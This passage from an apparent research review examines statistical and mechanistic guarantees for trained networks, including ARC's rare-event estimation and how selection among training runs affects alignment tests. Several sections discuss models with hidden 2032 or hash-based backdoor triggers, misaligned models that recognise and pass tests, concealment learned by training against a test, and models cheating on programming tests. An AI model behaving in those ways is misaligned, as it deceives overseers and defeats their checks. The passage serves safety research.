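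### Whether gradient descent resembles random guessing

Nobody trains useful networks by Guess & Check, and Buzaglo and colleagues point out that experiments with it become impossible beyond a few dozen training examples. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a network in small corrective steps, or one of its variants. The theorem applies to their training runs only if SGD reaches interpolators with roughly the same probabilities as random guessing.

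SGD need not match guessing closely. In the example above, 100,000 training examples would put the share of bad interpolators below 1 in 10^210. Even if SGD were up to 10^200 times as likely as guessing to land in any given set of interpolators, fewer than 1 run in 10^10 would be bad. But regions of weight space can differ in volume by factors far larger than 10^200.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They moved from the trained weights in random directions until the behaviour changed by more than a set amount, then used the distances to estimate the volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the chance that random initial weights would land in this region at 1 in 10^360,000,000. The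 method tends to underestimate volumes because a few unusually long directions contribute most of the total, and random sampling usually misses them. They reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close the result is to the true volume.

The idea under test, the volume hypothesis, is that training usually finds networks that generalise because these networks occupy more of weight space than networks that fit the training data equally well but do badly on new data. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training samples networks exactly as Bayesian inference would, with probabilities that depend only on the initial distribution and the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. In a simple mathematical model, gradient descent concentrates much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it doesn't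 sample fairly within a low-loss region. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume, which is a weaker form of the hypothesis.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities under training with those under Bayesian sampling. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment, stopping each one when it fitted all its training data, and counted how often each complete list of test-set answers appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with the Bayesian probabilities. The Bayesian probabilities were themselves approximations, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that the approximation usually requires infinitely wide networks. Counting also reveals little about answer lists that appear less than once in a million runs, and many such lists could together make up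 a noticeable share of runs.

Scherlis and Belrose found indirect support in "poisoned" image classifiers, which they trained to fit the normal training data but do badly on other images. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region than a normal one by the end of training, but a larger one for much of training. The comparison also measures only the region around one network of each kind, whereas the share of bad interpolators depends on the combined volume of all their regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that regions can be small individually but numerous.

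Two papers give evidence that random and trained networks generalise differently. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared random and SGD-trained networks that fitted small training sets perfectly. Wider networks generalised better, which the paper attributed to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse, whether random or trained. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proved that Guess & Check gets worse as width increases in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The paper describes this as the first proven case in which Guess & Check is inferior to gradient descent. In this setting Guess & Check improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed, so the effect of architecture seems to depend on the task.

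The amount of training data may explain some of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier experiments with opposite results had used training sets of different sizes. They estimated how many networks with binary weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

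Where the two methods differ, gradient descent has mostly been more accurate, so random guessing may give a conservative estimate of its average accuracy. The same inference doesn't hold for rare bad runs, because a method with a better average can still produce more extreme failures. None of these studies measured failures at the frequencies stated in the theorem. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical training favours the small set of bad interpolators. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) proves a related result and tests it with Guess & Check, because SGD might favour particular regions and violate the theorem's assumptions.

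### A safety test inside the training algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, avoid the question of how training finds a model. They require the algorithm to test its own result and allow it to return no model. They call such algorithms Seldonian.

The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g(w) above zero for an unacceptable model w. For a limit ε on the failure rate, g(w) would be r(w) − ε. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns for data D, the requirement is

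P[g(a(D)) > 0] ≤ α.

Their regression algorithm meets it as follows:

1. It splits the data into 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. It uses the smaller part to choose one candidate, looking for a model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. It runs the candidate on the larger part and calculates an upper bound on the undesirable behaviour.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

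For the upper bound, the algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality. When each example scores between 0 and 1, this adds √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) to the average over m test examples. With 10,000 examples, 8,000 go to the test. If α and the limit on the failure rate are both 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the candidate passes the test if it fails on at most 290 of the 8,000 examples.

The guarantee holds however the algorithm chose the candidate, because an unacceptable candidate passes with probability at most α and passing an acceptable one is not an error. The algorithm must keep the two parts of the data separate, since a candidate chosen using the test examples could pass just by fitting those particular examples.

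A model that passes may still be quite likely to be unacceptable, as with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's certificate. Suppose that 90% of candidates are unacceptable and pass 5% of the time, while the other 10% are acceptable and pass half the time. Then 4.5% of attempts return an unacceptable model and 5% return an acceptable one, so nearly half of the returned models are unacceptable, even though the algorithm meets its requirement.

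The randomness comes mainly from the data. Thomas and colleagues explain the 5% by imagining many complete training sets, each producing its own model. A designer can include the algorithm's random numbers in D, but α still isn't the share of runs that fail on one training set. If a developer tests many seeds on the same held-out examples, one unlucky set of examples could let many bad models pass. After k runs, the chance of having returned at least one unacceptable model can be as high as kα, so with α at 5% there is no guarantee after 20 runs.

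Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on the exam scores and later grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of their algorithm kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability. The probability is approximate because these versions replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which needs less data but relies on assumptions that may not hold exactly.

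Another experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the algorithm adjusts insulin doses and must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed harmful changes even though its objective penalised low blood sugar, while the Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials. The zero-failure bound puts the Seldonian algorithm's true rate of harmful proposals in that simulated setting below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

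Returning no model is acceptable in the diabetes example because the patient can keep the existing treatment. An algorithm that never returns a model would meet every safety requirement, so the approach is useful only if acceptable models pass reasonably often.

### When deployment inputs differ from the training data

All these guarantees apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones. If deployment is at most c times as likely as training to produce any given set of inputs, the bound is multiplied by c, as with Kalai's simulated environments. If c is 10, the PAC-Bayes limit of 9.5% becomes 95%, and a 5% limit from the safety test becomes 50%. The guarantees don't cover inputs that the training distribution never produces.

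In theorems about typical interpolators, a network counts as equivalent to the teacher if it gives the same answers on the inputs that the data distribution produces, whatever it does on other inputs. For McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, such a theorem could correctly guarantee good accuracy on ordinary held-out data for nearly every run, yet set no limit on errors in sentences with the subject and object swapped.

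The safety test is easier to adapt because its proof does not depend on where the candidate came from. A developer can train on one kind of data and test on examples from the intended deployment, and the guarantee applies to that deployment as long as the distribution of its inputs does not change. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether similar tests would still work if future data differed slightly from past data.

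### Failures that the loss barely registers

The bounds need many examples to show that failures are rare. The table gives the number of examples required to bound the failure rate at three limits. The PAC-Bayes column assumes zero training error, a KL that stays at 5,000 nats and an α of 5%. The interpolator column uses the network described earlier, with a δ of 1%. The last two columns assume a held-out test with no failures and an α of 5%.

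| Limit on the failure rate | PAC-Bayes | Typical interpolators | Held-out test, exact binomial bound | Held-out test, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48,000 | 71,000 | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 710,000 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 5 billion | 7.1 billion | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

An exact binomial test needs far fewer examples than either theorem, but it certifies only the checkpoint the developer tests. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice when failures are rare, because it allows for any score between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that pass-or-fail scores then vary very little.

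A network that differs from the teacher on only one input in a billion has a low enough error rate to count as good under the interpolator theorem. The theorem could therefore be correct even if nearly all the good networks behaved dangerously on that input, though it gives no reason to expect this.

More data won't help if the loss measures the wrong thing. In the skin-lesion system that relied on surgical ink, the ink also predicted the labels in ordinary test data from the same source, so a model that used the ink would count as accurate under PAC-Bayes. The bound can cover another measure of harm if that measure has a fixed range and the developer can evaluate it on every training example. Users of Seldonian algorithms make this choice explicitly by defining g themselves, and they need only be able to recognise the behaviour they want to avoid. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework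 doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

Developers need a way to estimate the probability of failures that they can describe but almost never observe. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proposes calculating these probabilities from the network's weights, instead of from observed failures, and training the network to reduce them. The method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

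## Verification from inside the trained network

Random test inputs usually miss very rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, explains that such failures still matter because a change in the inputs can make them far more common. His example is a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and switches from normal behaviour to something completely different if it finds them. Testing for this would require inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them.

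Triggers that use cryptography are harder to find. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaves only when its input has a particular hash, testers may have no practical way to find such an input. The check for that hash must still be somewhere in the weights, so analysing the weights might reveal it without an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

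Structure inside a model can also reduce the number of inputs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. ARC describes a case in which a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Measuring this by random sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million. The second method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

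### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a calculation based on a network's structure can always estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling, for about the same computing time. The "train and explain" form of the principle involves three algorithms:

- The training algorithm turns a seed s into weights, T(s).
- The explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation, π(s), which describes the structure of those weights. It can follow the training run step by step, and its running time is at most a constant multiple of the training time.
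- The estimator takes the weights, the explanation and a question c, and returns an estimate G(s, c) of the model's average output over random inputs.

If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average output is a failure rate. The question c is a part of the input that stays fixed while the rest varies. For example, c might be the subject of a request whose wording is random. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for a randomly drawn question. The explanation is written for a computer, and people may find it as hard to read as the network itself.

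Let m(s, c) be the true average output and v(s, c) the variance of the output between inputs. An estimate from N random inputs has an average squared error of v/N. The estimator must do at least as well on average over seeds and questions,

E[(G(s, c) − m(s, c))²] ≤ E[v(s, c)] / N,

in roughly the time that the model needs to process N inputs.

ARC's main version of the principle is that every possible setting of the weights has a short explanation that makes the estimator accurate on average over questions. This version doesn't average over seeds, so it would apply to every run of every recipe. But such an explanation could exist without a developer being able to find it and use it. The "train and explain" version doesn't cover every checkpoint, but someone can produce the explanation it requires.

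Lastly, the estimator must be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of zero, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural basis for extending that result to the other inputs.

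*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also acknowledges that the term has no clear definition. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can usually tell whether an algorithm qualifies, but that others don't yet have a formal definition to check this against. Until there is one, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a mathematical statement, although researchers can test particular algorithms against sampling.

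### What an average over seeds leaves open

The principle concerns the accuracy of an estimate, so it could hold even for a recipe that always produces dangerous models. It would still help a developer, because an accurate estimate would reveal the danger. How much it helps depends on how often the estimate can be badly wrong.

For outputs between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4. With N at 10,000, the mean squared error can therefore be as high as 0.000025. Suppose for simplicity that there is only one question. A wholly misjudged model, such as one that always fails but has an estimated failure rate of zero, has a squared error of 1. By Markov's inequality, up to 1 seed in 40,000 could produce such a model. Smaller errors can be more common:

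| Error of the estimate | Largest possible share of seeds |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 points | 1 in 400 |
| 1 point | 1 in 4 |

The limits are tighter when most models fail rarely, because the variance is smaller. If models fail on about 1 input in 1,000, the permitted mean squared error is about 1 in 10 million. That still allows 1 seed in 1,000 to give a model whose failure rate is one percentage point above the estimate.

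Random sampling is much more reliable for each individual model than a mechanistic estimate with the same average error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that 10,000 random inputs misjudge any checkpoint's failure rate by 10 percentage points or more is below 1 in 10^86. Sampling error also comes from an unlucky draw, so a developer can draw new inputs. The error in a mechanistic estimate may come from the training seed, in which case repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer.

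A developer can both test the model on inputs and analyse its weights. A few test inputs would expose a model that always fails, but they would miss the rare failures that weight analysis is meant to find.

The accuracy requirement is also weak for rare failures. Suppose every model fails on 1 input in a million and N is 10,000. An estimator that always returned zero would detect no failures, yet its squared error would be 10^−12, about a hundredth of what the requirement permits. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks contain so much structure. The safety benefit depends on this further improvement, which is not part of the principle itself.

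A small error averaged over questions can also allow a large error on one of them. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions, the squared error on one can be 1,000 times the average. With an average of 0.000025, the estimate for that question could be off by 16 percentage points on a typical seed. This matters to a developer who cares about one specific catastrophe, because they have not drawn that question at random.

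### Unlucky weights and unverifiable explanations

ARC decided not to make the estimator check the explanation before using it, although that would be an obvious safeguard. One reason was an example in which the training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is, purely by chance, far higher than its structure would suggest.

Suppose the algorithm tries a million settings whose average outputs follow a bell curve. The highest average output will typically be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. Every run includes this search, so nearly every seed ends with atypical weights. An estimator that treats them as typical will be wrong for nearly every seed, so averaging over seeds doesn't hide the error.

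The explaining algorithm can detect the search as it happens and record that the weights are unlucky. It can't give a short proof of this because the weights have no special structure, so the estimator has to accept the statement without verifying it. ARC considers this acceptable because the accuracy guarantee already applies to the explanations that the explaining algorithm produces, averaged over training runs. Requiring verifiable explanations would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed running time by the number of weights. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible, since the factor would be a billion for a model with a billion weights.

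Cryptography gives a further reason to watch training. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a behaviour were hidden in a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the behaviour develop might still know about it.

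This makes the method difficult for outsiders to use. An auditor who receives only the weights and an explanation can't tell whether the explanation is honest. To check it, the auditor would need to observe the training run or repeat it exactly. The explaining algorithm also needs as input everything that influenced the result, including any choice among several trained models.

### Results for wide random networks

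The strongest results so far come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Its untrained networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their inputs follow a bell curve. In the principle's terms, T returns random weights and the explanation is empty.

The method, cumulant propagation, tracks how the whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network:

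1. It starts with the known means and covariances of the inputs.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it calculates how these quantities change.
3. At each nonlinear step, it approximates the nonlinear function by a polynomial and updates the quantities again.
4. At the output, it returns the mean.

Means and covariances fully describe a bell curve. For more accuracy, the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network n units wide, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K for a fixed number of layers.

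To match the accuracy of N samples, the best version needs time proportional to N × n, while sampling needs time proportional to N × n². The calculation is therefore about n times faster once the network is wide enough. The proof assumes polynomial nonlinear functions, a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target. The error is an average over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors.

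The researchers also tested networks 256 units wide with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They compared the errors with those from sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

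The advantage shrinks with depth, and nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, adds that the algorithms often run slower than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers didn't optimise them for it.

The method did especially well on rare events. In a test with four hidden layers, it estimated the probability that an internal value would exceed a high threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, it kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the other methods tested down to nearly 1 in 57 million. Sampling with the same compute is less accurate than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695.

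This is good evidence that a calculation can detect events that sampling misses, but weak evidence about trained models, because random weights lack the structure that training adds.

### Trained networks

In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable here because training can make the higher-order cumulants as important as the lower ones. ARC instead puts the coefficients of a polynomial approximation of the network into the explanation, and believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. The estimate is an infinite sum built from these coefficients. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme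 cases.

No method yet exists for fully trained networks. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an explanation could specify which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track, with a small update after each training step. The center admits in its overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

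In experiments Hilton describes on small trained language models, testing from the outside worked better than verification from inside. The models were transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one to four layers and about a million weights. The rare event was the model's top prediction being one particular token, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model a billion times.

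In researchers' comparisons on trained models so far, the best method that used the model's internals beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling. It split the values in the final hidden layer into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, assuming the two parts were independent. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common, then corrects for the change. It needs a way to steer towards inputs that cause the event, so it could still fail on a model that produces the event only for a particular hash.

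### Problems that better estimates would not solve

The three conditions in the example might be correlated because of how people write requests, and the weights might not reflect this. No analysis of the model would then reveal the correlation. The Alignment Research Center accepts that researchers must learn such facts from data. It argues that this is safe because the world, unlike a model's weights, has not been optimised to fool anyone. That answers the worry about deception, but a small sample of requests still provides little evidence about rare combinations of conditions.

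A less ambitious aim would be to estimate the probability only as well as the model itself could. A model that acts only on a signal must be able to recognise it, so the network should contain the relevant information. It is hard to say what information the network contains about accidental failures, and there may be nothing in it that predicts how often an odd combination of words will cause one.

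Long outputs make the calculation even harder. A chatbot can reach the same harmful sentence by a huge number of unlikely routes, each depending on the text it has already written. If it can search the web, the estimate must also cover what it might find there. Hilton agrees that a practical method must handle models that produce long outputs and run other programs, and calls this "scarily ambitious".

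Someone also has to choose a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests randomising the details that are hard to fake, such as the president's name, so that at least some combinations look convincing. The method would then need to detect only a small probability of the trigger, without a working example. This approach fails for a model that waits for the factors of a very large number nobody can yet factorise. Any ordinary distribution written today would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would barely reflect the danger. ARC recognises this case and says that the distributions must include some that nobody can feasibly sample from. Hilton suggests defining such a distribution by a property, for example all inputs with a certain hash, but no existing estimator can handle a distribution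 defined this way for a trained model.

ARC ultimately wants to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Training could do this either by making the model safer or by finding weights whose danger the estimator underestimates. The principle is that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for a given training algorithm. It offers limited help here because the training algorithm would itself use the explanations, so the two algorithms would have to be designed together.

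### Proofs that do not rely on trust

Another approach accepts a less precise result in return for certainty. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a different random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. They then looked for short proofs that each model's accuracy was at least some stated value.

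A detailed study of one model found a simple mechanism. The model gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements of the other models' weights showed the same pattern.

Each proof has two parts. A general theorem shows that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights of this architecture. A computer then performs the calculation on the weights of one model. If the explanation is wrong for that model, the bound will be low but still valid, so relying on it doesn't require the kind of trust that relying on ARC's estimator does.

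| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, mean of 151 models | Approximate operations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Test only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the calculation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than testing every input. It shows that a model is wrong on at most 4.7% of inputs on average, when the true figure is 0.08%. That limit is almost 60 times the true rate, and the shortest of the three proofs gives a limit more than 370 times the true rate, so neither is useful for showing that failures are rare.

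The explanation transferred well between seeds. The accuracy guaranteed by the second proof had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across the 151 models. If the explanation holds for all of them, the zero-failure bound on the share of seeds for which it doesn't hold is 2.0%. A developer wouldn't need to rely on that bound, because running the calculation on a new model takes little time and gives that model its own guarantee.

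*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. The main obstacle to using them on larger models is the part of the network that no explanation covers. Gross and colleagues found that the effects of this part look like noise and are usually small, but that a proof must cover their worst possible combination. Suppose 100 components each shift a score by 1 unit up or down. If the shifts are independent, the total is typically around 10 units, but a proof has to allow for 100. ARC's estimators avoid this worst-case assumption by presuming independence unless there is a reason not to, but they lack the certainty of a proof.

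### Whether an explanation carries to the next run

The networks that pick the largest number all learned essentially the same mechanism, but networks trained on other tasks may not. Some of McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models used sentence structure while others mostly ignored word order, so a correct explanation of a model from one group would be wrong for the other.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the internal features of nine Pythia-70m language models trained from different seeds. At each point in these models, 512 numbers represent what the model has computed about a token. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express these numbers as a combination of a few features. Each autoencoder has an encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction in the 512-dimensional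 space.

Judging by the decoders, the models seemed to have learned the same features. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a reasonably similar direction in another model's autoencoder. The best matches had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical.

The autoencoders nevertheless failed when McCann applied one model's to another model. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. The mean scores were negative from the output of the third layer onwards. He then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' internal numbers. Applying this rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked completely random by several measures.

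McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but the evidence is mixed. A random rotation in 512 dimensions turns almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original position. Even the best match among the few thousand directions in an autoencoder would then usually have a similarity below 0.2, so a random rotation can't explain matches of 0.91. The decoders might instead match because, for example, the autoencoders started from the same random directions and changed little during their own training.

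Good reconstruction is also an easy test to pass. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to track nested brackets, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same means and covariances as the model's real internal numbers. A stricter test is whether a feature activates on the same text in both models. The average correlation between the Pythia models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The rotation recovers part of what the models have in common, but most features still behave differently from one run to the next.

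Explanations of what each component does also transferred only partly to other models. McCann measured how much removing each of ten components harmed one bracket-tracking model, and used the results to predict the effects in four others. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though all five models gave nearly the same answers.

These results mean that a developer who monitors a model through its internal features needs to refit and test the monitor after every retraining. Explanations can also go out of date within a single training run. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia model at step 3,000, where it explained 91% of the variance. On the same model at step 143,000, its score was −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised this only to 0.73. An explaining algorithm of the kind ARC proposes would have to track such changes throughout training.

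## When the run is selected rather than drawn at random

A claim about most runs applies to a run drawn at random from the training recipe. Developers often train several models and keep one, and that choice can make failing runs rarer or more common among the models they keep.

Selection can do only limited harm. If a developer trains n models and keeps one, that model can come from a failing run only if at least one of the n runs fails. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is 9.6% for ten runs with δ at 1%. The chance of keeping a failing model reaches this limit only if the developer picks a failing run whenever there is one, which could happen if the fault also raises the score the developer uses to choose. For example, a model that has learned to cheat on programming tests might get the highest programming score.

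### Keeping a model because it passed a test

Selection can also improve the odds. Suppose that each run has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 runs, 100 produce aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 produce misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Since 180 runs in 1,000 pass, this takes about 5.6 runs on average.

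The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. This may leave the chance of an aligned model at 10%. Suppose that, for every misaligned model that fails the test, a small change to the weights would make it pass while leaving it equally misaligned. Training can then remove the penalty without fixing the misalignment. Every model passes, so the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones.

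Discarding failed models doesn't change the remaining ones, so the test stays as accurate as it was. The 50% figure follows from arithmetic, while the 10% figure is a judgement about where training would lead. Much real development falls between discarding failed models and training against the test, because developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to train next. The more closely those decisions follow the test scores, the more the process resembles training against the test.

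Retraining helps much less when aligned models are rarer and the test is weaker. If 1% of runs produce aligned models, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests with independent errors would multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and raise the chance to about 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models 45% of the time, only about 1 run in 118 passes all seven.

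### When training against the test is better

The odds that a passing model is aligned are the product of two factors:

odds after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test.

Training against the test usually reduces the first factor, but it may increase the second. In the first example, it would reduce the ratio of pass rates to 1, from 9. It would still be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models above 50%.

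The number of runs a developer can afford also matters. A developer with a budget of one run cannot retrain, so training against the test helps if it raises the chance of an aligned model above 10%. With a budget of three, a developer who must use the third model if the first two fail has a 23% chance of ending up with an aligned one, so training against the test needs to beat only that figure.

An increase is more plausible if the penalty applies early in training. A weak model may be unable to fool the test, so the penalty might change its aims, and later training might leave those aims in place. Once a model can fool the test, the same penalty may only improve its concealment. A very capable model might also pass at the end of training even without training on the test, in which case keeping the test separate gains nothing.

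Some tests do harm even when used only to filter models. If a test favours models that report few mistakes, an honest model with small faults could fail more often than a dishonest one. Discarding the models that fail would then lower the share of aligned models among those that remain.

### Faults that all the runs share

The 50% figure assumes that each run has an independent chance of being aligned. Runs of one recipe share their data, architecture and objective, so they might all be aligned or all be misaligned. If 10% is instead the chance that the whole recipe produces aligned models, and the test still errs independently on each model, the figure depends heavily on the number of attempts.

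| Run on which a model first passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second | 10% |
| Third | 1.2% |

A misaligned recipe also eventually produces a passing model, after ten runs on average. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes therefore ends up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Reporting only the final pass hides the earlier failures, which are evidence against the recipe.

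Retraining helps even less if the test can't detect the shared fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the training data give every run a fault that has no effect on the test. In the original example, the chance that a passing model is sound then falls from 50% to 40%. More retraining and more tests of the same kind can never raise that chance above 80%.

Selection makes a hidden fault more common when the fault helps a model pass the test. Suppose that 10% of runs produce aligned models, which pass 90% of the time, and 80% produce openly misaligned models, which pass 5% of the time. The remaining 10% produce misaligned models that recognise the test and always pass. The developer's test removes most of the openly misaligned models, but 43% of the models that pass are misaligned ones that recognise the test, about four times their share of all runs.

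### Reporting the best of several seeds

Developers and researchers also choose between runs by their scores. Suppose a recipe's failure rate follows a bell curve across runs, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the expected lowest failure rate among several runs.

| Runs | Average failure rate of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
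| 10 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% |

Someone who trains ten models and reports only the best makes the recipe look almost twice as good as it is. Reporting an average doesn't prevent this if the researcher chooses which runs to include. The best three runs out of ten average 6.8%, which would look to a reader like a careful result from three seeds.

Whether the chosen checkpoint is better than average depends on why the runs' scores differ. If the runs truly differ, the best of ten fails on about 5.4% of inputs, and only the claim about the recipe is wrong. If the scores differ only because of test noise, the checkpoint also fails on about 10%. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 training, real differences between runs accounted for about a twentieth of the variance. The best of ten runs would score about 0.23 points above average on the test set, but its true advantage would be about 0.01 points. Testing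 the chosen model on fresh data corrects the claim about the checkpoint but not the one about the recipe.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of this practice on 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes each. The study used AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and inflated it on 92% of the datasets. In a second experiment, the increase was smaller for random forests, which combine many partly random decision trees, at 0.016 with ten seeds and 0.026 with a hundred. It was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model every time.

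The inflation shrank as the datasets grew. It averaged 0.137 with 50 rows of data, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. The 5,000-row figure comes from a different group of datasets, which may explain part of the drop from 0.059. Roth did not test seed selection on neural networks, so these figures don't show how large the effect is for language models.

The choice of seed can change the sign of a result. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined methods for improving a model through further training and repeated two of them with three seeds. One method raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points with the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the others. The first seed's run was tested on more problems, but it still showed a gain on the 175 problems that all three runs shared. A paper that used only that seed would have reported an improvement, although the three changes average to almost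 zero. The other method improved accuracy with every seed.

For image generators, which training seed ranks best can depend on how researchers summarise the results. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared 25 training seeds, using ten sampling seeds to generate images from each model. The training seed with the best single result was not the one with the best average.

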